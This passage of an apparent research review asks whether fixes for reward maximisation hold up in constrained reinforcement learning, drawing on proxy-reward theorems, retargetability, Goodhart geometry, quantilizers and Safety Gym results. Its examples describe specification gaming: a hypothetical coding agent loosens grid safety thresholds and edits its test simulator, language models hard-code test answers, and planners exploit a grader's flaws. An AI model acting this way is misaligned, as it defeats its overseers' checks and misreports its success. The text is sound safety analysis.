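|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because users had too little of what it measures. Past the second row it does harm, and gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy score lowers diversity and well-being by 2 points.

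The loss in this example is limited because pushing diversity below zero would free no more of the resource, since the square of a negative number also counts towards the 100. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, which here means roughly that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. Fully optimising the proxy then brings utility down to u or lower, however low u is. The compactness condition holds, for example, if every attribute brings less and less utility per unit of resource as it grows.

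Supporters of the view can point out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box, so their result doesn't depend on whether it plans. They can also argue that a penalty for one more harm only adds an attribute to the proxy, so the theorem still applies as long as another attribute is missing. Strictly, a cost limit doesn't fit the model, because a proxy has to keep rising with every attribute it contains, and a limit of 25 treats average costs of 5 and 25 as equally good. But the training objective, J_R − λJ_C, does fit as long as the multiplier λ is positive, because it keeps rising as cost falls.

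The robot and its vase only partly fit the model. If the vase stands in a corner, avoiding it takes no extra time, so there is no shared resource and no reason for training to sacrifice the vase. The robot also has only 1,000 steps in which to hit the vase, which limits the loss. Real training may stop well before the proxy reaches its maximum, and in the table, stopping early would be an advantage.

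The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a human who keeps updating it can secure steady improvement. At each update, the proxy should contain the attributes that bring the most utility per unit of resource. In the first row of the table, a unit of resource brings seven times as much utility through revenue or quality as through diversity or well-being, so the original proxy is a good choice. In the second row, all four are equal, and the human should stop the robot. The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the human's updates and reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so helps raise the proxy. Without the second condition, the best worst-case strategy is to switch the robot off immediately.

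This counts against the claim that repeated corrections must fail. But a human who follows this procedure has to know, before each update, what matters most. The programmers in Arbital's heroin story learn about each harm only when the AI proposes it.

### How much the designers would have to specify

To show how much the designers would have to know, Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could change the reward to prevent either trick once they knew about it. Marklund and colleagues accept that no single failure is inevitable, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

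In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe at random, and a share q of outcomes is safe. The agent, which knows its environment perfectly, can bring about any given outcome only with a small probability p. The designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to rank roughly 1/p safe outcomes near the top before one of them is likely to be possible. If the result is to be safe with probability V, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designers want:

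(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

If p is one in a million, q is one in a hundred and V is one half, this comes to about 2.3 million bits, the size of a small image file, which designers could easily supply. The conclusion that designers cannot supply enough information holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Marklund and colleagues think this is realistic for the coding agent, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the designers might need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

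The random assignment also means that an agent learns nothing about similar outcomes when it learns that one is safe. An extension lets an agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but the requirement is just as large if a whole group is as hard to bring about as a single member.

The result concerns very capable agents. In the same model, random behaviour is harmless, and an agent under the right restrictions leads to a better outcome than having no agent. The result therefore gives little reason to expect disaster from a robot with two controls.

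### Retargetable decision-makers

Training never maximises perfectly, so the case also needs an argument that weaker selection produces similar results. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace maximisation with a looser requirement. A decision-maker takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and selects an outcome with some probability. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a fixed rearrangement of θ turns every θ favouring A into one favouring B. Swapping the rewards of two outcomes is one such rearrangement.

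Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man. Suppose the character can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and that the rewards for these endings are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. If death has the reward of 10, a maximiser dies, but swapping the rewards of death and the cherry keeps it alive. Death gets the 10 in only two of the six ways to assign the rewards. More generally, if n rearrangements each retarget the decision-maker, and no two of them produce the same version of θ, then at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. Staying alive keeps more endings open, which Turner and Tadepalli count as a form of seeking power.

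A decision-maker that picks an ending at random also qualifies, because it is more likely to end up in the larger set whatever the rewards are. A decision-maker that always picks death does not qualify, because changing the rewards never changes its choice.

Turner and Tadepalli then treat a whole training procedure as the decision-maker, which takes in a reward function and produces a trained policy. They discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which a player collects items from many rooms. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, explores too little to leave the first room, so rewards for items elsewhere can't change what it learns. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms might learn to stay in the first room and take the key under one reward function, and to fetch a sword from another room if the designer swaps the two rewards. They speculate that better algorithms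 will generally be more retargetable. Their arguments are semi-formal, and they trained no agents to check them. They also warn that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal.

Their theorem is only loosely connected to prohibitions. It is about how many reward functions lead to each set of outcomes, whereas a designer who adds a penalty changes one reward function in one place. The theorem also does not involve similarity, so it gives no reason to expect the new behaviour to be close to the forbidden one.

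The idea of retargetability is more useful here than the theorem. If changes in reward had no effect on the behaviour a training procedure produced, a new penalty would have no effect either. If the penalty does have an effect, another behaviour has to replace the penalised one, and it will tend to be whatever still scores well.

For example, suppose a robot can reach its goal by a route through a hazard zone for a return of 10, a route that hits a vase for 8, or a long detour for 4. Training is so weak that the robot takes each route with a probability proportional to its return, so it hits the vase 36% of the time and takes the detour 18% of the time. The designer then adds a penalty that reduces the hazard route's score to zero, and trains the robot again. The robot now hits the vase 67% of the time and takes the detour 33% of the time. The penalty has almost doubled how often it hits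 the vase, even though the robot is far from being a maximiser.

A robot that chose evenly between the open routes would also hit the vase more often, going from a third of the time to a half. A rise in the unpenalised harm is therefore weak evidence by itself. Comparing it with the change in detours helps, because use of each route rises by 17 percentage points when the robot chooses evenly, but when its choices depend on return, use of the vase route rises by 30 points and use of the detour by only 15.

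### The geometry of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why this happens when training optimises a proxy reward instead of the true one. When there are finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward function corresponds to a direction through this solid. The angle between two directions shows how far the two rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies in the same order.

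Training on the proxy roughly follows the path along which the proxy reward rises fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, both rewards rise at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it turns to run along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The path turns again at each further face, and the proxy reward rises more slowly after each turn, so late in training there is less proxy reward to gain and a greater risk of losing true reward.

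A limit on average cost, which Karwowski and colleagues do not study, is also linear in the occupancy measure, so it cuts a new face into the solid. Suppose an episode offers a robot 40 chances to take a shortcut. Each time, it can go through a hazard zone, which saves 2 seconds and adds 1 to the cost, or across the vase, which saves 1 second and adds nothing to the cost. The robot starts out taking no shortcuts, and the steepest path adds two shortcuts through hazard zones for every one across the vase.

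Without a cost limit, training reaches a point where the robot uses all 40 chances, taking about 27 hazard shortcuts and 13 vase shortcuts. It can then save more time only by replacing vase shortcuts with hazard shortcuts, so it ends with 40 hazard shortcuts and no vase shortcuts. With a limit of 25, the robot reaches the limit before it uses all 40 chances, when it takes an average of 12.5 vase shortcuts. From there it can save more time only by taking more vase shortcuts, so it ends with 25 hazard shortcuts and 15 vase shortcuts. The limit raises the final number of vase shortcuts from 0 to 15, although the training procedure includes no search for a substitute.

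Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such losses are by generating small problems, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew a true reward at random and made ten proxies by mixing it with a second random reward. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and later fell. In most of the rest, stronger optimisation did not lower the true reward.

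Stopping early prevented every fall, as long as the designer knew an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem.

None of these experiments used neural networks. Karwowski and colleagues computed the policies with value iteration, which requires knowing the full rules of the problem. They expect most training algorithms to follow roughly the steepest path, but a network that cannot represent every policy might not be able to. The 19.3% figure also depends on random rewards, and a cost function written by a person may miss less, or miss something more important.

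### What the view predicts

If a designer penalises a behaviour and retrains the robot, this view predicts that the robot will adopt a close substitute, provided that the substitute escapes the penalty and earns more reward than the harmless alternatives. If the designer then penalises the substitute and retrains the robot, the next-best substitute should replace it. The substitutes should usually be close to the old behaviour because training changes the weights in small steps from their current values, and because behaviour that resembles high-scoring behaviour often scores well for the same reasons.

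Stronger training should make substitution more frequent, because better exploration finds more substitutes and stronger selection favours the best of them more heavily. In the example with three routes, if the probabilities were proportional to the square of the return rather than the return itself, the robot would cross the vase 80% of the time after the penalty instead of 67%. An exact maximiser would cross it every time.

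If the robot does not substitute another harm for the penalised one, a supporter of the view can always reply that the robot explored too little, that training stopped too soon or that the other harm did not raise the return. A fair test therefore requires showing beforehand that an unpenalised harm raises the return and that the robot can find it in training. It also requires retraining the robot after adding the penalty, because the view does not apply to a network whose weights stay fixed.

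## The case that it does not carry over, and the view that it holds by degree

Once training ends, the robot's behaviour depends on its trained weights. Alex Turner, co-author of the retargetability theorem, has argued since 2022 that people who expect training to produce a maximiser misunderstand what reward does to a network.

### Reward as reinforcement

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, a family that includes the algorithms Ray and colleagues tested in Safety Gym. The agent acts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely in similar situations. Reward is a number in the update formula. The robot's network does not receive it as an input and need not represent it.

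Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot's network is using at the time, which recognise rubbish and guide the robot to put it in the bin. The presses don't strengthen any computations about the button, because the network hasn't been performing any. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize it, since pressing it would only change the robot's future behaviour, perhaps away from collecting rubbish.

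Turner concludes that trained agents will not, in general, care mainly about reward. He also concludes that a reward function in practice builds habits, and so does not express how good outcomes are. On this view, subtracting λ for each step in a hazard zone weakens whatever computations drove the robot into the zone, without giving the robot a wish to keep its cost low.

Textbook theorems showing that some learning algorithms end up with an optimal policy seem to contradict Turner. He answers that these theorems require the agent to explore far more thoroughly than any real agent could, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

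Another objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce networks that pursue reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object on the training floors, training also selects for driving to red objects. Similarly, a robot with an average cost of 25 might have learned to keep a running count of its cost, steer away from circles, or turn whenever one sensor reading is high. The selection argument therefore fails to prove that robots pursue reward, but Turner's reply doesn't establish which of these things a given robot has learned.

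Turner makes some exceptions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over all possible futures, maximises reward by design, and he suspects that whether an agent does so depends on how much of its computation goes into run-time search. He has also become less confident about language models. Before any reinforcement learning begins, they are trained on text that discusses reward, so they may already tend to pursue it, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that tendency.

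People who think that the argument about maximisers carries over can accept nearly all of this. They need only specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A robot that drives across a vase to save time does this without any interest in reward. Turner agrees that specification gaming is separate from an interest in reward. He says that language models often game specifications, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests, and that his argument never ruled this out. His argument gives a reason to doubt that a trained robot will look for new ways to raise its score, but not that training will strengthen a harmful shortcut the robot has already come across.

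### Searching for an evaluator's mistakes

In later essays, Turner discussed designs in which one part of an AI proposes plans and another part grades them. If the first part aims only for high grades, it will look for plans that the grader overrates. This gets worse as it considers more plans, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the grader overrates the plan it grades highest by about 1.5 with 10 plans, 3.2 with 1,000 plans, and 4.9 with a million.

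Turner thinks the remedy is to avoid building agents that want high grades. He imagines a mother whose son is wasting his time at school. She could make him want to work hard, or make him want to carry out plans that she would grade as hard work. At first the boy studies in either case. But if he wants high grades and becomes very clever, he will notice flaws in his mother's judgement. She may, for instance, grade a plan more highly if it involves a teacher she finds attractive. He will then make plans that exploit these flaws. A boy who wants to work hard may also misjudge some of the plans he compares, but he has no reason to look for the ones he would misjudge.

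So an agent can plan without being a maximiser in the sense the older argument requires. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the best is planning, but the search is too small to turn up a plan that exploits an odd flaw in their judgement. Turner adds that considering every possible plan is wasteful, because the agent must then also work to protect its judgement from the worst of them.

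Some critics reply that competition will favour maximisers, because an agent that searches harder will beat one that doesn't. Turner thinks the opposite, because the harder search wastes effort. Neither side has measured which agent does better, and the answer probably depends on how easy the grader is to fool.

A different reply applies more directly to constrained robots. Many training methods use a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward or cost. If the critic underestimates the cost of an action, training pushes the policy towards that action until new experience corrects the critic. The training process, rather than the trained robot, is searching for the critic's mistakes. Turner objects to agents that are motivated by grades, and he says explicitly that his objection does not cover the grading of behaviour during training.

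### Ordinary faces and the most face-like face

Yudkowsky claimed that human values are fragile. If an AI's goal included everything people value except avoiding boredom, for example, the future that best met that goal might be one perfect moment repeated again and again. His examples assume that somebody writes the goal down and leaves something out. Networks often learn concepts from large numbers of examples instead, and Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that this makes such omissions much less likely.

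Grace compares this with saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but networks trained on photographs of faces almost never do. She looked at the faces one generator produced and found almost none with an unusual structure, though one was made of neon green goo. She suggests that a network might be close enough if it learned human values as well as networks have learned faces.

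Critics answer that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent with a goal looks for whatever scores highest. They ask what the most face-like image possible would look like. One way to find out is to take the generator's most probable output, and somebody who did this with a well-known generator got an ordinary face. The other is to search for the image that scores highest on a network that rates how much images resemble a face. Both sides expect that image to look strange, because the search would find inputs on which the network is wrong.

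Grace's defenders reply that nobody has to use a scoring network that way. Modern image generators combine a score with a model of what images normally look like, so the results score well and still look ordinary. The critics accept that this works for faces, which are common in the training data, but doubt that it works for plans, because an agent that stays close to what people have done before cannot do anything very new.

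If designers trained the constrained robot's cost function on thousands of recorded accidents, including some with vases, it would probably cover vases. But constrained training would then search for behaviour with a high return and a low predicted cost, which is closer to searching for the highest-scoring image than to drawing a typical face. The face example is therefore good evidence that a network can learn what a harmful collision looks like, but much weaker evidence that its predictions will stay accurate when a policy is trained against them.

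An agent can also recognise something without giving it weight in its decisions. A robot may have an excellent model of where vases are because it needs one to steer, and use that model to plan the shortest path through them.

### Patches written as rules and patches learned from examples

In Arbital's heroin story, programmers write each penalty as a separate rule. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its designers tell it not to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They add a rule about blue vases, then one about red vases, and so on for ever more specific colours.

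Armstrong proposed giving the robot the same patches as examples and having it work out what they have in common. After a few, it might infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. Even the first patch needs some learning, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place or light. He hoped that varied enough examples would let an AI infer very different prohibitions, such as one against imprisoning small children, though he left open whether this was possible. He also worried that the AI might learn to manipulate the person providing the examples.

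Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, an old program, shows what can happen when the patches are rules. It designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required part of each fleet to stay out of battle as fuel ships. Eurisko used warships as the fuel ships and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules so that swapping took time, but the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of the resulting designs, damaged ships sank themselves to avoid slowing the fleet down. Eurisko searched explicitly for good designs, so it is more like the maximiser in the original argument than like a trained network.

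Whether learned patches do better depends on which rule is easiest to learn. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", so a network that favours simple rules will probably generalise as Armstrong hoped. But the simplest rule is sometimes wrong. If a person gives reward by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the data may be that button presses are good. The Safety Gym robot could have a similar problem if its sensors report circles and vases as separate readings. A rule about circles would then be simpler than one about harmful contact in general, and a penalty for circles would teach the robot nothing about vases.

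In reply to the criticism that constraints only move the specification problem, Ray and colleagues conjecture that dividing instructions into dos and don'ts will make safety requirements easier to learn and to reuse in other tasks. For example, a learned cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building, while a learned reward for assembling widgets may be of little use for assembling doodads. They also expect agents to meet safety requirements more reliably when those requirements are separate from the task.

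The example is persuasive about the cost function, but a cost function affects a standard robot only during training. A robot trained on widgets doesn't use it when it starts on doodads, so the designers would have to retrain the robot with the old cost function. A new task can also create new ways to do harm. If doodads contain a toxic powder, a cost function that covers only striking people won't penalise exposure to the powder, and the original criticism applies again.

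### How hard the agent searches

Many of these disagreements shrink if the argument about maximisers can hold by degree. Grace describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through a system that also controls the windows, to one near the far end that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the computation is intractable. She also imagines a household robot made entirely of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably, but nobody should expect it to find strange new ways to do so.

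Grace argues that if maximisers tend to cause harm, buyers will prefer less goal-directed systems. She concedes that the market will still produce more goal-directed systems than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains in more detail what changes as optimisation becomes stronger. It proposes that four forms of Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also describes, tend to appear in the following order.

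- Regressional: the measure differs from the goal, so the options with the best measurements are partly the ones it overrates.
- Causal: the measure only accompanies the goal, so changing it achieves nothing. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases and stops doing so in extreme ones.
- Adversarial: another agent deliberately manipulates the measure.

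Edge instantiation is an extremal failure, which would explain Yudkowsky's warning that patches that work on weak agents will not work on strong ones.

More search can also help, however. In the example of the grader, suppose that the plans also differ in true quality, with the same bell curve. On average, half of the top plan's high grade is then real, and searching more plans still leads to better ones. Now suppose that one plan in 10,000 uses a harmful trick that raises its grade by 100. An agent that considers 10 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one and choose it.

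*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results on this difference. Selecting harder for the measure remains useful if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the error. As extreme errors become relatively more common, harder selection first stops helping and then does harm. So the effect of a stronger search on the robot depends on whether its floor has rare shortcuts that are very profitable and harmful.

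Karwowski and colleagues measure how strongly a trained policy optimises by how much its training objective favours randomness. One of their methods uses an entropy bonus with weight α. For a single choice, the resulting policy picks each option with probability proportional to e^(return/α), so it nearly maximises return when α is small and chooses almost evenly when α is large.

The effect on substitution is easy to calculate for the robot with three routes, where the hazard route returns 10, the vase route 8 and the detour 4. A penalty then rules out the hazard route, and the designer retrains the robot.

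| α | Takes the vase route before the penalty | Takes it after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34% | 56% |
| 4 | 33% | 73% |
| 1 | 12% | 98% |

Before the penalty is added, the strongest optimiser hits the vase less often than the others because it almost always takes the hazard route. After the penalty is added, it hits the vase more often than the others. A designer who tested it before adding the penalty would have seen little sign of this problem.

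The intermediate view's weakness is that it gives no threshold. Nobody can read the α of a real network from its weights. If harmful shortcuts are rare, a modest increase in search may take a robot from almost never finding them to finding them regularly.

### Quantilizers

Designers might instead choose how hard an agent searches. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the quantilizer, an agent proposed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random. With q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions a human might take.

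The safety guarantee follows from the fact that a quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution D. If h(a) is the harm done by action a, and is never negative, then:

expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a)

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a. Suppose that people driving the robot by remote control hit the vase in 1 episode out of 200. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the fastest tenth of their drives. In the worst case all the drives that hit the vase are in that tenth, and the quantilizer hits the vase in 1 episode out of 20. With q = 0.01 the limit is 1 in 2, and with q = 0.005 there is no protection left. A maximiser would hit the vase every time if that were the fastest route.

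The worst case is the relevant one here, because a shortcut through the vase makes a drive faster and so moves it towards the top of the ranking. But the calculation works even if nobody has thought of vases. *Embedded Agency* compares it to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is very likely to be safe even if nobody knows which apple is rotten.

The guarantee depends on the people who supply the distribution. According to *When to use quantilization*, teachers may forget to mention some failures, but they should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as a limit k on the average unmeasured loss in the human demonstrations. If the vase is worth 10 points of return, the human drivers lose an average of 0.05 points per episode, and a quantilizer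 with q = 0.1 loses an average of at most 0.5. The quantilizer is certain to do better than plain imitation if the fastest tenth of drives earn over 0.45 points more than the average drive.

Carey also shows that whether quantilizing is the right choice depends on how the measured score can err. Quantilizing has the best guarantee if the score may greatly overestimate true performance but can underestimate it only by up to a fixed amount. If the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. If the score may greatly underestimate performance but can overestimate it only by up to a fixed amount, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilizing. Adding a bonus for imitation to the reward does not replace quantilizing, because the agent may still choose an action that no human would take, and then nothing limits the loss.

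Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor measures. A car meant to reach a finishing line earned reward for being far to the right, a one-legged robot meant to hop forwards earned it for leaning forwards, and a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, agents trained by reinforcement learning scored well on the measure but badly on the real task. The quantilizers, networks trained to imitate the top fraction of human demonstrations, did better on the real task.

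A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The experiments therefore support the claim that limiting optimisation reduces gaming, but give only mixed evidence that quantilizers are worth using.

Long tasks are harder for quantilizers, and MIRI notes that ordinary ones behave poorly in repeated games. If a robot quantilized every decision separately with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of three decisions could become 1,000 times as likely as under human control, so the robot has to quantilize over whole episodes or policies instead. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents in reinforcement learning and leaves open how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns. *The Problem with Metrics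 is a Fundamental Problem for AI* adds that quantilizers give up some performance and depend on how well people understand what a safe distribution looks like.

Standard constrained training does not produce a quantilizer. CPO, for example, limits how far each update moves the policy, but after thousands of updates the policy may be very far from where it started. That starting point is usually an untrained network, which nobody has a reason to trust.

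### White vases and blue vases after a new penalty

Suppose a robot often takes shortcuts through white and blue vases, and its designers forbid it to hit white ones. If they only announce the rule and don't change the robot's weights, then on Turner's view its behaviour won't change. Only a robot that searches at run time could respond immediately, as with the ninth hazard zone.

If the designers add a penalty for hitting white vases and train the robot again, the views differ on how often it will hit blue vases, which carry no penalty. It should hit more of them if training acts as a search and the blue vases lie on fast routes. It should hit fewer if Armstrong's hope about learned patches is right, because it would learn to avoid vases in general. On Turner's view, the result depends on what the network was responding to when it hit the white vases, so the penalty alone is not enough to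 predict it. If the network was responding to vases of any colour, collisions with blue ones should fall too.

The intermediate view predicts that the number of blue-vase collisions depends on how intensive the search is. Brief retraining might teach the robot to avoid all vases. With much longer training, it may occasionally hit a blue vase, save time without a penalty and learn to treat the two colours differently. Collisions with blue vases would then fall at first and rise later, so an experimenter who stopped early would see only the fall. In a quantilizer, the penalty could also move drives through blue vases up the ranking, but their share of the quantilizer's drives could not exceed 1/q times their share of human drives.

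## Do trained agents settle at the limit, and what puts them there?

If an adaptive multiplier works as intended, an agent trained under a cost limit of 25 should finish with an average cost of about 25. Many agents in published experiments do, but others finish with almost no cost, and some finish with two or three times the limit.

### Safety Gym's results

In 2019, Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 constrained tasks, one for each combination of three robots, three jobs and two obstacle densities. The robots were Point, which has two controls; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. The jobs were reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. The limit was 25 on every task. Each algorithm had three training runs per task, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the network's starting weights and other chance events in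 training).

Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, are standard policy-gradient methods that ignore cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add an adaptive multiplier to them. The fifth algorithm is CPO. To average over tasks, Ray and colleagues divided each agent's return by PPO's return on the same task, and calculated a violation score:

violation = max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C of PPO − d)

PPO therefore scores 1 on both measures.

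| Algorithm | Return | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |

The adaptive multipliers removed nearly all of the excess cost, but return fell to between a quarter and a third of PPO's. CPO kept over three quarters of PPO's return but left 59% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to approximation errors in CPO, and point out that their finding contradicts the results in the original CPO paper.

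The violation score counts only cost above the limit, so a score near zero doesn't show whether an agent finished at the limit or well below it. With a limit of 25, an agent with an average cost of 24 and one with an average cost of 2 both score 0. A small positive score is also ambiguous. If PPO has a cost of 65 on some task, a score of 0.026 is an average excess of about 1, which could come from one run that finished at 28 and two that finished anywhere below 25. The learning curves in the same paper are more informative because they plot average cost in its original units, with a dashed line at the limit. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained agents kept cost at the desired level and that Lagrangian methods enforced the limit more or less reliably, but their tables contain only the normalised scores.

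The Doggo results show that an agent can respect a limit without behaving like a constrained maximiser. Without a limit, PPO taught the four-legged robot to walk and earn high returns. With a limit, PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return on the Doggo tasks was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054, while both had violation scores of about 0.02. A constrained maximiser with only the skills of the unconstrained robot would have done better. It could walk as that robot does in a small share of episodes and stand still in the rest. As long as standing still incurs little cost, this keeps the average cost within the limit and earns the same small share of the unconstrained return.

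### Adaptive and fixed multipliers compared

In a study revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and reported final costs in their original units. In four of the tasks, the Point robot drives in a circle, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. The other four are velocity tasks, in which a simulated legged body runs forwards and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it spends above a speed limit.

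They first trained agents with 25 different fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on every task, with ten seeds each, to measure the return achievable at each level of cost. From these curves they chose the fixed multiplier that should produce a cost equal to a given limit. They then compared it with the standard adaptive multiplier and with a PID multiplier, at two limits per task. In total, the experiments took 2,480 PPO runs of 35 million steps each. The table gives averages over the last 5% of training under a limit of 25, with standard deviations over the ten seeds.

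| Task | Adaptive: cost | Adaptive: return | Fixed: cost | Fixed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 19.9 ± 7.7 | 41.8 ± 10.3 | 4.8 ± 3.9 | 45.2 ± 1.1 |
| Goal | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 22.8 ± 1.9 | 25.5 ± 1.8 | 23.8 ± 0.9 |
| Button | 26.7 ± 2.3 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 14.1 ± 4.9 | 3.8 ± 1.1 |
| Push | 25.4 ± 2.4 | 4.4 ± 2.1 | 28.1 ± 5.9 | 5.0 ± 3.5 |
| Hopper | 24.5 ± 6.2 | 1,683 ± 38 | 6.3 ± 6.3 | 1,292 ± 604 |
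| Walker2d | 22.6 ± 5.6 | 3,128 ± 77 | 3.0 ± 3.8 | 2,669 ± 61 |
| HalfCheetah | 22.3 ± 15.1 | 2,746 ± 541 | 4.8 ± 3.0 | 2,862 ± 67 |
| Ant | 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,387 ± 23 | 0.5 ± 1.0 | −2,602 ± 6,697 |

With the adaptive multiplier, average cost finished between 20 and 28 on all eight tasks. It also changed with the limit, finishing between 7.8 and 9.6 on the four driving tasks under a limit of 10, and between 315 and 382 on the four velocity tasks under a limit of 400.

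Agents settle at the limit more consistently on some of these tasks than on others. On Goal, the standard deviation is 0.6, so practically every run finished at about 25. On HalfCheetah, it is 15.1, so most runs finished well away from the average of 22.3. Spoor and colleagues add that a method that meets the limit on average may still produce individual runs that break it, and they ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

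Agents trained with fixed multipliers finished with costs from 0.5 to 28, although each multiplier was meant to produce a cost of 25. Spoor and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to smoothing the curves before reading the multipliers off them, which could have made the values slightly wrong. As in the two-route example, a small error in λ can change the cost a great deal.

The paper mentions two further limitations. Its experiments used only one setting of the PID multiplier, with the derivative term switched off, and only one algorithm, PPO. In preliminary runs on Circle with SAC, which learns from stored past experience, the achievable combinations of return and cost were different and less favourable.

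### Cost that brings no return

On some tasks, agents can clearly get more return under a higher limit. The adaptive agents on Goal had a return of 6.6 at a cost of 9.1 under a limit of 10, and a return of 22.8 at a cost of 25.5 under a limit of 25. Each extra unit of cost came with about one extra unit of return, so an agent that stopped at a cost of 9 under the higher limit would give up most of the return it could get.

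By contrast, Hopper, a one-legged runner, gained no return from a looser limit. Under a limit of 25, its return was 1,683 ± 38 at a cost of 24.5. Under a limit of 400, its return was 1,683 ± 141 at a cost of 358 ± 35. It spent over 300 more steps per episode above the speed limit under the looser cost limit. Ant, a four-legged runner, did worse under the looser limit. Its return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 ± 1,055 while its cost rose from 28 to 323 ± 163.

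An ideal maximiser can't lose return when the designer loosens a limit, because every policy that was permitted before is still permitted. For Hopper, more return also seems to have been available than the adaptive agents earned. A fixed multiplier chosen for the limit of 400 produced a return of 1,980 ± 624, though at a cost of 429 ± 199, slightly over the limit. Spoor and colleagues' curve of return against cost for Hopper rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, is much flatter up to about 300, and then rises again. The adaptive agents reached the costs at the high end of this curve but not the corresponding returns.

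The adaptive multiplier is a simple explanation. When cost is far below 400, the multiplier falls and training barely discourages speeding. The agent can then drift into speeding even if it earns nothing by it. The limit's position on the curve therefore matters. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at limits on both the steep and the flat parts, for example at 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper.

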